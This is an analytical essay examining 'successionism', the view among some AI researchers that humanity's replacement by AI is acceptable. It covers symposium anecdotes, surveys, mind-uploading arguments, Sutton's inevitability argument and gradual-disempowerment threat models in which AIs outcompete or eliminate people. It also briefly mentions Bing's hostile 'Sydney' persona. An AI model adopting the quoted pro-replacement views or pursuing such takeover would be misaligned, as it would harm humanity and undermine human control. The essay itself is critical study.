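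Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answers the insult by saying it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. He thinks even Page would side with humanity against an alien fleet that came to kill everyone, however advanced the aliens were. This is a good reply to anyone who welcomes a violent succession, but according to Tegmark, Page expected a good outcome. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AIs if they didn't want to do it by force.

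### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it in Vox on 28 May 2026. The organisers let her in on condition that she quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers.

Later, over drinks on a hotel balcony, she sat opposite a biologist who wanted to merge humans with AI. He would have AI work out how to do it and then "take it off the leash", so that it would control its own evolution and, by extension, ours. He said not everyone would make it through the transformation and only a select group would reach the next stage. Samuel's account doesn't say what he thought would happen to the rest, who might live on much as they do now or might die. Moravec, by contrast, proposed that the people who stayed behind would have a pension and a planet to live on.

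The man beside her, a researcher at a major AI company, said it was okay if humans didn't survive at all. He said the AIs had been trained on human text, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level," he told her, "I'm okay with it."

He plainly accepts replacement, and his reason is a version of the framing of AIs as our descendants. But if it is enough that machines trained on human writing go on running, he should be equally okay with a virus that kills everyone but leaves the datacentres and power stations working. "On the cosmic level" is also a large qualification, and he may feel quite differently about his own family.

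Because the speaker is anonymous, nobody can ask him whether Samuel understood him correctly or whether he was half joking over a cocktail. He might lead a research team or have joined the company a month earlier. He might also be the source of someone else's anecdote, in which case two reports would describe the same man. But he would probably have been less frank if Samuel had insisted on naming him, since the attendees knew that most people find their view repugnant.

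A symposium on the worthy successor can't show how common successionism is, because it attracts people who are interested in the idea. Samuel writes that successionism isn't a fringe view, and she points to attendees from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But people can attend without agreeing. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. If Faggella was right, the view is rare everywhere else. Attendees also disagreed with each other, and some were transhumanists who wanted to keep a version of humanity going.

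Samuel also uses her article to urge readers to develop a new humanism before the successionists win, so she has a reason to present them as a growing force. That doesn't make her quotations less reliable, but it is a reason for caution about words such as "influential". Chin and colleagues cite her article as evidence that ideas of succession have "gradually gained momentum", but an account of one evening can't show a trend. Their other example is a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI, and they grant that some such movements may not have lasted long.

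Another journalist, Jasmine Sun, reports on the people who build AI in San Francisco. The summary of an interview with her, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), lists belief in a worthy successor among their motives, alongside genuine optimism, technological determinism and fear of a "permanent underclass". This makes it less likely that Samuel generalised from one odd evening, but the summary does not indicate how many people hold the belief.

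### What Lanier has heard

Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft computer scientist who helped pioneer virtual reality and has spent decades among AI researchers, reports in Price's Wall Street Journal essay that some of them feel people can't be trusted on the subject of AI. They think a "mind virus" makes people favour human beings, when people should get out of the way. Lanier told Price that few people hold this view, but that those who do are in positions of influence. Landymore's article uses Lanier's conclusion, "It's not something one can ignore," but its headline leaves out his point that few people believe this.

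Lanier gave a fuller account to Sean Illing of Vox. He described a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become devoted to their human child when they should be devoted to the AI of the future. Lanier then offered a more ordinary explanation. He said one of the young men had a partner who wanted a child, and that young men have always found reasons to put that off.

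The story is good evidence that people in AI say such things aloud but, as Lanier saw, weaker evidence that they believe them. It also leaves unclear what future they have in mind. "Get out of the way" could mean giving up control or ceasing to exist, and a man can decline to have children without saying that everyone else should die out.

Lanier's estimates of how many people think this way are hard to reconcile. He told Illing that the attitude was common, though not the dominant one, but told Price that the believers were few. Perhaps he meant that many people toy with the idea but few are committed to it. Either way, he was describing people he happens to meet, and he has not published a count.

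### Critch's estimate

Critch, who introduced the word "successionism", runs a company called Encultured AI and works about one day a week at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. In his 2024 post, also on the Effective Altruism Forum as *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he writes that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this on talking to hundreds of colleagues, and says many of them told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

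The post uses the range "1-10%" twice, first to describe AI developers now and then in a forecast about the public. Critch predicts that 1-10% of all humans will gradually come to tolerate an economy that no longer serves people, until AI systems have replaced them too. A reader who confused the two ranges could conclude that hundreds of millions of people already accept extinction.

Critch knows more about this than an outsider, since people told him their views directly. But he doesn't say how many colleagues he spoke to, and if there were 300, his range would cover anything from three to thirty of them. His colleagues also aren't typical, because he has worked on the risks of AI since 2012, much of that time around Berkeley, where people discuss human extinction far more than an engineer who writes crop-monitoring software probably does. Worry about extinction draws many people to that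 community, which would make his estimate too low for the whole field. He may also attract people who enjoy saying shocking things to him, which would make it too high.

The estimate also covers only successionists in Critch's narrow sense, who accept human extinction within our lifetimes. It excludes people who would welcome a slow, voluntary handover over five centuries, so it could be right even if a much larger share accepted succession in a milder form.

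Critch argues that even a small share matters. Much safety research tries to make AI systems obey their users, and an obedient system would also obey a user who didn't mind if humanity died out. Successionists don't need to agree on their reasons, or even state them, to work together. This is a reasonable worry, but one developer in twenty can't do much against the other nineteen without unusual power. So Lanier's claim that the believers are influential matters as much as Critch's percentage, and neither of them gives figures for that influence.

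### What researchers say about extinction

The best-known survey numbers come from AI Impacts, a group that polls researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The 2,778 participants in its 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% to future AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The question combines two outcomes that belong under different claims. Extinction caused by AI is replacement if the AIs carry on afterwards, while severe disempowerment is an extreme case of ceded control. A researcher who answers 5% may give 4% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, or the reverse. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the result a "human extinction" figure, leaving out disempowerment. IT Brew asked Katja Grace, who leads the survey, whether 5% was good or bad news, and she said it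 was "totally bad". She said that over the long term, any goals that don't prioritise human welfare will come into conflict with humans.

The answers also don't measure approval. A successionist who expects people and AIs to live together happily would answer close to zero, while one who expects extinction and doesn't mind could give the same answer as a safety researcher who dreads it. Another question in the survey is about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be for humanity, with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". That is a natural example, but a person who thinks extinction would be fine has no way to say so.

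The same gap appears in the public argument of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning in a post that spread widely. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people were alarmed to find that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Giving such odds and continuing to build AI doesn't show that a researcher secretly approves of that outcome. The researcher may think that someone more reckless would otherwise build it first, or may want the salary.

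### Counting arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong counted arguments instead of people. They used episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast (April 2018 to March 2026), except two they couldn't obtain. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately split each summary into conclusions and their premises, and a third compared the two versions and settled on a final one.

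This produced 1,943 conclusions. Models labelled each one optimistic, neutral or pessimistic, and grouped the chains of reasoning that relied on the same causal story. The researchers then arranged the stories under a few underlying questions, one of which is whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They list 20 optimistic chains under that question and 16 pessimistic ones. These are the main stories that bear on succession:

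| Causal story | Label | Chains | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves threats such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens | Optimistic | 6 | They survive, with AI's help |
| AI carries life from Earth to other planets | Optimistic | 4 | Their legacy lasts even if biological humans die |
| Futures with people, machines or hybrids are not threatening | Optimistic | 3 | Open |
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | They end up marginal or obsolete |
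| Machines outlast fragile biological humans | Pessimistic | 2 | They don't survive over cosmic timescales |
| Competition favours artificial minds | Pessimistic | 2 | AIs displace them |

Not all of the 20 optimistic chains endorse succession. In the largest group, AI protects humans. The four chains about carrying life into space come close to successionism, but most of their forecast also appears in the two pessimistic chains about fragile humans. In both, machines have better long-term prospects because they can hibernate and repair themselves and people can't, but optimists and pessimists draw opposite lessons from this.

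The study labels one chain, listed under a different question, even more strangely. It counts the chain as optimistic, though the speaker argues that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by biology. The speaker reasons that an AI that wiped us out would probably do so for some higher purpose and let the universe go on doing something interesting, whereas a biological disaster would kill everything on Earth. Both claims are doubtful, since an AI might destroy humanity for a worthless purpose, and a disease that killed every human would leave most other species alive. An "optimist" about existential risk in this study may therefore be someone who expects humans to survive or someone who minds less if they don't.

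The study also suggests that open disagreement about the value of human survival is rare. The researchers compared opposing arguments and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. On existential risk, only about 11% of these were about values, although value judgements made up nearly 17% of the premises. Most were about forecasts or cause and effect. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control is impossible, both treat extinction as unacceptable.

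However, the method may miss successionists. Speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, and the models filled them in by assuming that each speaker was coherent. If a guest says only that AI will probably keep humans around, so there is no need to worry, the natural premise to supply is that human extinction would be bad. The models would supply the same premise for a guest who privately didn't care. The researchers anticipated the objection that silence can hide a conflict of values. They reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that a separate project, in which opposing experts argued for months, also found that the disputes were mostly about forecasts and causes. This reply is fair for most experts, who presumably do think extinction is bad, but it wouldn't help much in finding any who don't.

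Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. They judged whether the models had extracted the arguments correctly, not whether "optimistic" was a good label for them. The counts also don't measure the opinions of AI scientists, because one guest can supply several chains and Fridman's guests include investors and neuroscientists.

### The survey nobody seems to have run

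No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers which kinds of succession they would accept. The closest is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which surveyed several hundred AI researchers and members of the public. It asked whether developers should try to build AI that has experiences, try to avoid building it, or never build it, and whether governments should ban it. The answers don't measure attitudes to succession, because a researcher could favour conscious machines and still want people to govern them.

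A survey to count the AI scientists who welcome succession would have to describe each future without using the word "succession", and ask about approval separately from likelihood. It could present several futures and ask about each, "Suppose this has happened by the year 2300. However likely you think it is, would you try to prevent it, accept it, welcome it, or say that people ought to bring it about?"

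| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Replacement without force | "No biological humans are alive, because people chose to have fewer and fewer children. AIs that were never human run the world." |
| Replacement by force | "No biological humans are alive, because AIs killed the last of them, who wanted to live. AIs that were never human run the world." |
| Merger | "Some people have joined their minds to computers, and they run the world. Those who refused live on as ordinary humans." |
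| Ceded control | "Billions of humans live in comfort. AIs make all the major decisions, and humans cannot take that power back." |

The descendant framing describes a relationship rather than an outcome, so it needs to be tested differently. Half of the respondents could read that the AIs "are humanity's children" while the other half read the same futures without those words. If the first half were much more accepting, the phrase itself would be affecting people's judgments. The survey should also say whether the AIs have experiences. Alexander's conditions for a successor include consciousness, distinct individuals, and some interest in art and philosophy, and a respondent who shares those conditions can't judge a future whose description doesn't mention them.

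Some researchers might not admit that they would accept human extinction. A list experiment lets pollsters estimate how many would, without asking anyone to say so directly. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, about 5% agree with the sensitive statement.

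This method would be imprecise. If answers typically vary by about one statement, a sample the size of AI Impacts' would leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it couldn't reliably distinguish Critch's 1% from his 10%. An anonymous direct question would have a margin of less than one point, but it would work only if people answered honestly and respondents resembled non-respondents. Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If successionists were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, a true share of 5% would appear as nearly 10%.

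## Do merger, descent and coexistence differ from replacement?

Critics of succession doubt that merger and ceded control differ from replacement, though a survey that offers them as alternatives presupposes that they do. The critics suspect that a person who merges with a machine eventually becomes just a machine, that calling AIs our children does nothing to keep humans alive, and that people who have lost all power over the world will sooner or later lose their place in it. If the critics are right, some of the scientists who sound gentle are describing a slower replacement.

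### Replacing a brain part by part

Moravec's robot surgeon is the best-known argument that merger is different from replacement. It describes an operation with no moment at which the patient could have died. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec 1986), the patient is awake, and the surgeon begins with a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface of her brain. It maps the clump without damaging it, writes a program that behaves the same way, and runs the program on a computer beside her. It then fits tiny relays around the clump, so that the rest of her brain can take its signals from either the neurons or the program, and gives her a button that switches between them. If she presses and releases the button and notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch to the program permanent and removes the neurons. It repeats this clump by clump until her mind runs on the computer, which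 it then installs in a new body.

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) retells the story with a harsher ending. The surgeon removes the brain in layers, and when the surgeon lifts out its hand, the empty body "goes into spasms and dies". The patient experiences a moment of quiet and dark, and then her new eyes open.

Losing 100 neurons can't kill anyone, since a minor stroke destroys far more, and if no single swap kills the patient, it seems the whole series can't either. But as an old puzzle about baldness points out, a man who loses one hair at a time still goes bald, though no single hair makes the difference. The patient might likewise die gradually, and the gradual method would hide her death without preventing it.

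Moravec gives the patient the button to rule out the possibility that her experience is fading, but the button can't do that. If the program copies her neurons' signals exactly, it also produces the signals that make her say she feels fine, so she would say it whether or not her experience was fading. A defender can answer that it would be very strange for a clear-headed woman's experience to fade while she sincerely described the colours in the room. That is a good answer, but it still depends on whether a program can have experiences at all, and nobody knows how to test that.

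Moravec offers other methods for "the squeamish". A machine could scan the patient's whole brain at once and build her a new body while she waits. Or she could wear a small computer, perhaps as a pair of glasses, that watches her for decades, learns to anticipate her every response, and takes over her life in a mechanical body when she dies. Few people would call the second method survival, because the patient dies and a very good impersonator takes her place. Yet her neighbours might not be able to tell the impersonator from a patient who had gone through the surgery, so merger and replacement could look exactly alike from the outside.

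### Who survives the surgery

Philosophers ask what it takes for a person to go on existing over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most writers on the question since the early twentieth century hold some psychological-continuity view, on which you are whichever future being inherits your memories, beliefs, preferences and capacity for thought. The main rivals are brute-physical views, on which you are whichever future being has your body or is the same living organism. Moravec called the physical view "body identity" and the psychological view "pattern identity". He argued for the second, on which a person is the process going on in the head and body, and everything else is "mere jelly".

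The rival views agree about an implant and disagree about the surgery:

| What happens | Psychological continuity | Same living organism |
|---|---|---|
| An implant works alongside an intact brain | She survives | She survives |
| The surgeon swaps her brain clump by clump | She survives, if a program can have a mind | She dies with her body |
| A scanner copies her brain and destroys it | Disputed, since some versions also require physical continuity | She dies |
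| A wearable mimic takes over at her death | Doubtful, since the mimic learned her habits from outside | She dies |
| A company trains an AI on millions of people's writing | Nobody in particular survives in it | Nobody survives in it |

Copying a person raises a problem for the psychological view. Moravec imagines a transmitter that takes a traveller apart and sends her description to two receivers, so that two travellers step out. He holds that both are her. Some psychological theorists instead add a rule that a person doesn't survive branching, because one woman can't be the same individual as two women who differ from each other. Moravec argues that killing one copy immediately would destroy nobody, but that killing one after a year would be murder, because by then she would be a unique person.

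Perhaps identity is the wrong thing to care about. Derek Parfit argued that a person has reason to be concerned about whoever is psychologically continuous with her, even if that person is not strictly her. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that the philosophers Eric Olson and David Shoemaker also treat identity as irrelevant to self-concern, and disagrees with them. Olson thinks that we are organisms, so he could hold that the patient dies in the surgery and that it would still make sense for her to care about the upload's future as she would about her own. A biological account of survival therefore doesn't show that merger is as bad as replacement.

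Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, applies these theories to humanity as a whole. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people gradually replace everything except the upper brain or the nervous system with artificial parts. Anyone who thinks we are essentially living organisms has to call this our extinction, even if the artificial parts work perfectly. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and concludes that they should adopt a psychological view of what we are.

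That choice runs into the same trouble as Kurzweil's broad sense of "human", because an AI that no human ever merged with could also count as one of us if it had the right kind of mind. Sauchelli accepts that a world containing only such AIs might then not count as our extinction, but doubts that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness. So the theory that lets merger count as survival also makes replacement much easier to excuse. Its defenders can avoid excusing replacement if they separate being one of our kind from being the continuation of a particular person. A dying woman doesn't survive in a stranger's baby, even though the baby is one of us. Merger differs from replacement only if particular people survive, however humanlike the other minds are.

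### When the machine part keeps growing

The surgery is a single operation, but the mergers that Kurzweil and Altman describe would take years, as machines did more and more of a person's thinking. Suppose the machine part starts by doing 1% as much thinking as the biological part, and that this amount doubles every year while the brain stays the same. After n years the biological share of the total is 1 / (1 + 0.01 × 2ⁿ), which is about 76% after five years, 9% after ten and 0.01% after twenty. The machine part overtakes the brain during the seventh year.

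Nothing has happened to her brain in that time. The same organism is alive, and her memories and plans have carried over from each year to the next, so she can count as having survived under both kinds of theory. But if someone cut the connection in year twenty, she would be left bewildered, with an ordinary brain, while the machine would lose a ten-thousandth of its capacity. By then she might have about as much influence over her extended mind as one citizen has over a government. A merger can therefore become a way of ceding control, even if the person survives it.

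The contents of the machine part matter more than its size. If it grew by taking on her memories and serving her aims, we can fairly call it more of her. If a company sold the same system to ten million other customers, 99.99% of her thinking would run on the same product as theirs, and she might have more in common with a stranger on the same subscription than with herself twenty years earlier. Her brain could still set the goals, as a rider steers a much stronger horse. Moravec describes a hopeful case of this kind from Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advancing senility writes programs to replace each ability as she loses it, choosing every addition herself.

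Moravec did not expect individuals to stay separate for long, though. Uploaded people could share memories and skills directly, and since somebody else would usually have better ones, the temptation to swap would be overwhelming. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences," he wrote, and "larger, communal egos" would replace the idea of "you". Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes a 1993 essay in which Moravec concedes that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Moravec compares the change to sexual reproduction, in which each organism is a temporary bundle of genes that later generations recombine. The comparison is accurate about genes, but it offers individuals no reassurance, because the organism dies.

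### People who refuse or can't pay

Moravec wanted to merge with machines because he couldn't bear to be "grandly upstaged" by ones that had to explain their discoveries to him in baby talk. But if he had the surgery and his neighbour refused it or couldn't afford it, he would upstage his neighbour.

In the doubling example, suppose that one person in a hundred merges. After twenty years, each of them does about 10,500 times as much thinking as an ordinary human, and the other 99% of humanity do less than 1% of the world's thinking between them. Someone who joined ten years late and had to start with AI doing the same 1% of her thinking would stay roughly a thousand times behind for as long as the doubling continued. If she could buy the latest model instead, she would catch up immediately, so the price would matter more than when she joined.

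According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, unaided workers will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. If the teams are more efficient but their work reflects different values from the work of unaided people, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want, even though every team still includes a human.

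Refusing to merge would also be harder than it sounds. Someone can manage without a smartphone today, although banks and car parks make it awkward. Managing without a machine mind would be much harder if employers, judges and landlords all had one. Moravec's plan to send converts into space would have avoided this problem, but Kurzweil and Altman have no such plan. For people who don't merge, merger therefore looks like ceded control, because they would depend on the goodwill of people who had become much more powerful.

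### Are AIs our descendants?

People could call AIs our descendants because of where they came from, what they inherited or who brought them up. Most human children have all of these connections with the same parents, so families rarely need to ask which one counts. But an AI can have one of these connections to us without the others.

Humans made AIs, but that alone doesn't make AIs our descendants, since humans also made motorways. Sauchelli considers a wider notion of kinship, under which a later species could count as ours if it evolved from us and could still appreciate and develop our culture. This definition covers only biological organisms, so it excludes AIs. Without that condition, a chatbot that can explain *Hamlet* would have some claim to be a cultural successor, though it is doubtful whether it appreciates anything.

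Today's chatbots inherit their language and most of their knowledge from human writing, and companies train them to act on values that some people hold. But traits can also pass from one AI to another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about them, and the character entered the text from which later models learned. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney's temper may have come from human writing originally, but the more AIs learn from other AIs' writing, the less of their inheritance comes from humans.

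Upbringing is currently the weakest connection between humans and AI. A company trains a model for a few months, mainly to serve customers, and retires it when a better one is ready. If kinship is a choice, as Sutton told Patel, people who chose AIs as their children would presumably want to spend longer raising them.

The best argument for the descendant framing works even if AIs don't resemble children, because it rests on how little we will resemble our own distant descendants. A child carries half of each parent's DNA, and a grandchild carries about a quarter of each grandparent's. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the average share is below 0.1%, and many descendants carry none. Values change too. A devout farmer of 1700 might be more shocked by his descendants in modern Amsterdam than by a foreigner of his own day, and people may change even more over ten thousand years.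 Greaves writes, in a passage that Sauchelli quotes, that it would not in itself be a cause for concern if our successors evolved into a distinct species. The philosopher Toby Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to as part of humanity. If we wish our distant descendants well, knowing almost nothing about them except that they come after us, it seems arbitrary not to wish AIs well too.

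This argument succeeds against anyone who values the distant future only for its human DNA. But it concerns people nobody alive today will meet, and indifference about who lives in the year 12,000 is not a reason to make way for AI in 2060. Biological change is also slow enough that each generation knows its parents and its children, whereas an AI as strange to us as our descendants in the year 12,000 could arrive within a year.

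Ordinary children don't displace all their parents at once either. About one person in 130 dies each year, and about one in sixty is a newborn. Newcomers are always a small minority, and they arrive helpless and spend nearly twenty years learning how to live from the people already here. This lets a society exchange almost all its members within a century and remain recognisably the same. By contrast, companies could copy the first good digital mind, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. They would arrive as capable adults, with no older majority to bring them up.

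Parents also care what their children become, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, and people sometimes put off having a baby because they couldn't yet look after one. If AIs were our children, we would have more reason to be careful about which ones we brought into the world and when. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue that people shouldn't resist is therefore drawing the opposite conclusion from the one it supports.

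The framing also raises the question of why kinship should count. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies carry on. Sauchelli isn't persuaded and asks for a good reason why that sort of kinship should matter. People who appeal to kinship on behalf of AIs need to give one too, because if attachment to human bodies doesn't count because it is only family feeling, family feeling towards machines doesn't count either.

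### The case for trade

Economists have a standard reason, comparative advantage, to hope that people could live beside much more capable AIs. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or tend 100 gardens, while a person can do one unit of research or tend one garden. The AI gives up ten units of research for each garden it tends, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives her five units of research for each garden she tends, both gain. David Ricardo used this argument in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything with less labor.

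The argument shows that she is better off trading than not trading, but not that she will earn enough to live on. If a copy of the AI can tend gardens for the price of its electricity, competition will push her wage down towards that price. A human body needs about 100 watts of food energy, five times what Sutton's company hopes an entire artificial mind will use. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after tractors arrived, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The argument also assumes that the AI won't take the garden.

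Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts instead from biology, where species such as bees and flowers meet each other's needs. The model's equations describe how humans and AIs serve one another in physical, psychological and social life, with a penalty for conflict and a term for governance. Under its assumptions, Chakraborty derives conditions in which the system settles into the same state of coexistence from any starting point. In the simulations, good governance leaves almost no domination, but too little can let one side dominate and too much can suppress development. This supports coexistence under rules, but the model assumes rather than shows that each side depends on the other. In the real world, people would still have to have something that AIs needed, and somebody would have to be able to enforce the rules.

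### What happens to people nobody needs

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will stop being needed. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't require anyone to want succession. Kulveit also wrote the essay that explains successionism as a way to escape painful thoughts.

The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make coffee for people because people have wages to spend, which they earn because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs human policemen, who can refuse an order. Harmful ideologies are limited too, because one that ruins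 its believers tends to disappear with them. If AIs take over the work, the policing and the spreading of ideas, people lose these protections, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked.

Competition makes the change hard to refuse. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals. Once people expect AI to do a job, they stop training for it, which makes the AI more necessary. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people have money, but they rely on a state that no longer needs them.

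Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions, which is ceded control. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. The paper concludes that this could end in extinction, since humans need a lot of resources.

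A person could pass from one condition to the other without her income falling. Suppose her income grows by 2% a year while the price of necessities grows by 5%. After fifty years she has 2.7 times as much money, but necessities cost 11.5 times as much, so she can buy less than a quarter as many. This may not happen, because AI might also make food much cheaper, as better farming has over the past two centuries.

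The best real-world evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of their citizens' taxes and can therefore ignore them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the chunk of text that a model processes), also uses these states as a warning, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly comfortably. Moravec even used the Gulf states as a model for humanity's pension. The Gulf supports only half of the argument, because its citizens have little say in government but have kept their incomes. However, its rulers are human families who share a religion and a language with their subjects and have reason to fear an uprising. An automated state with automated police might not sympathise with its citizens or have reason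 to fear them.

Kulveit and colleagues also compare relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples have little influence on the countries around them, though their art and their links with one another are in some ways livelier than ever. The comparison is more alarming than it first seems, because they lost most of their land and much of their population before they reached this position.

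### A stable end or a stage

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these stories drift towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies have usually interpreted upheaval and acted on it, sometimes before it happened. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it, and the expectation of powerful AI might similarly cause conflicts that change the course of AI. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

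This is a good objection to anyone who treats the slide as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and argue that it will be difficult because companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People have the most leverage early on, because strikes work only while employers need workers and mutinies work only while rulers need soldiers. But they may be comfortable then and see no reason to resist. By the time they are hungry, employers might no longer need them enough for a strike to work.

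It can be hard to tell when that point has passed. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about government around 2049, people could keep their votes and formal authority after losing real power, because every decision made without them would leave them less able to judge the next. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People who let AIs manage the electricity grid but could still dismiss them have only delegated the job. The test, then, is whether an election could overturn something the AIs had decided.

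Chin and colleagues summarise a distinction drawn by Bales. AIs disenfranchise people when AIs play the key part in deciding humanity's future, incapacitate people when they undermine people's power to get what they want, and dominate people when they actively exercise power over them. Disenfranchisement alone means that people have ceded control, and they might live with that happily for a long time. It becomes a stage on the way to replacement if incapacitation follows and nobody can stop it.

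If powerless humans faced even a 0.1% chance each year that the AIs would get rid of them, they would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. Human rule also carries dangers, such as nuclear war, so this doesn't prove that people are safer in charge. But if they are in charge, they can work to reduce the danger instead of hoping that somebody else will. AIs would give up little by leaving Earth alone, as Schmidhuber expects them to, because the planet receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Even so, indifferent AIs could still wipe people out, as people did the dodo.

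### What keeps each claim distinct

Merger differs from replacement if a machine can have a mind, if particular people survive in it, and if their own aims still direct the part that does most of the thinking. The people who don't merge must also be able to go on living. If a million people merged and the rest could no longer afford to eat, the rest would have been replaced. People who declined would need land, income and legal protection that didn't depend on keeping up with those who merged.

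Describing AIs as humanity's descendants differs from endorsing replacement only if it comes with a promise about the parents, for example that living people and any children they choose to have will keep their place, and that AIs will arrive slowly enough to learn from them. A scientist who makes that promise is defending coexistence. Kinship is a reason for affection, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep their place.

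Coexistence in which people cede control remains distinct from replacement if something other than their usefulness protects them. One possibility is that people keep a way to take power back, but then they haven't ceded all of it. The other is that the AIs want people to live well and keep wanting this through every later version of themselves, in which case human survival depends entirely on the AIs' character.

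## How moving between the claims blunts criticism

If people permanently cede control to AIs, what happens to them will depend on what the AIs are like. Sutton thinks something close to a permanent handover is bound to happen, and he gave Patel a four-part argument for it. The argument is his most explicit case for succession, but it establishes much less than he needs to recommend succession.

### Sutton's four-part argument

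1. No government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said these four things seemed "clear and sure to happen". He concluded that succession is "sort of inevitable", either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans".

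Sutton's argument depends on the lack of a world government, because a united humanity could halt AI development. But there would have to be no such government for as long as the research takes. If understanding intelligence takes two centuries, governments have that long to learn to cooperate. At present a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments could slow AI down a great deal even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. Sutton could answer that preventing succession would take an agreement that nobody ever breaks. That makes succession likely over a long enough period, though "sure" still seems too strong.

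Sutton's claim about power is shaky among people, since the best mathematicians rarely run governments, but it is much more plausible between species. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that tigers and gorillas are fiercer than people, yet their survival depends entirely on us. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who observed that less intelligent things have rarely controlled more intelligent ones. Both men regard this as a reason for alarm, so a person can accept Sutton's claim about power and draw the opposite lesson from it.

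Together, the four parts of Sutton's argument show at most that humans will lose control. They don't show that humans will go extinct, because gorillas have long lived under human power and some are still alive. They also don't show that AIs are our offspring or that we should approve of succession. Suppose very intelligent aliens landed tomorrow. Humanity would have no common government to face them with, and they would be the most intelligent beings around, so by Sutton's reasoning they would gain power. But nobody would call them our offspring or feel obliged to be proud of them. Sutton needs separate reasons for pride, and he admitted to Patel that some possible outcomes are bad.

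### The moves that deflect an objection

A critic has to argue against one version of succession, and the criticism does not apply if the speaker turns out to have meant another. Some speakers may switch versions on purpose. Others have probably never distinguished them, but the effect on the criticism is the same.

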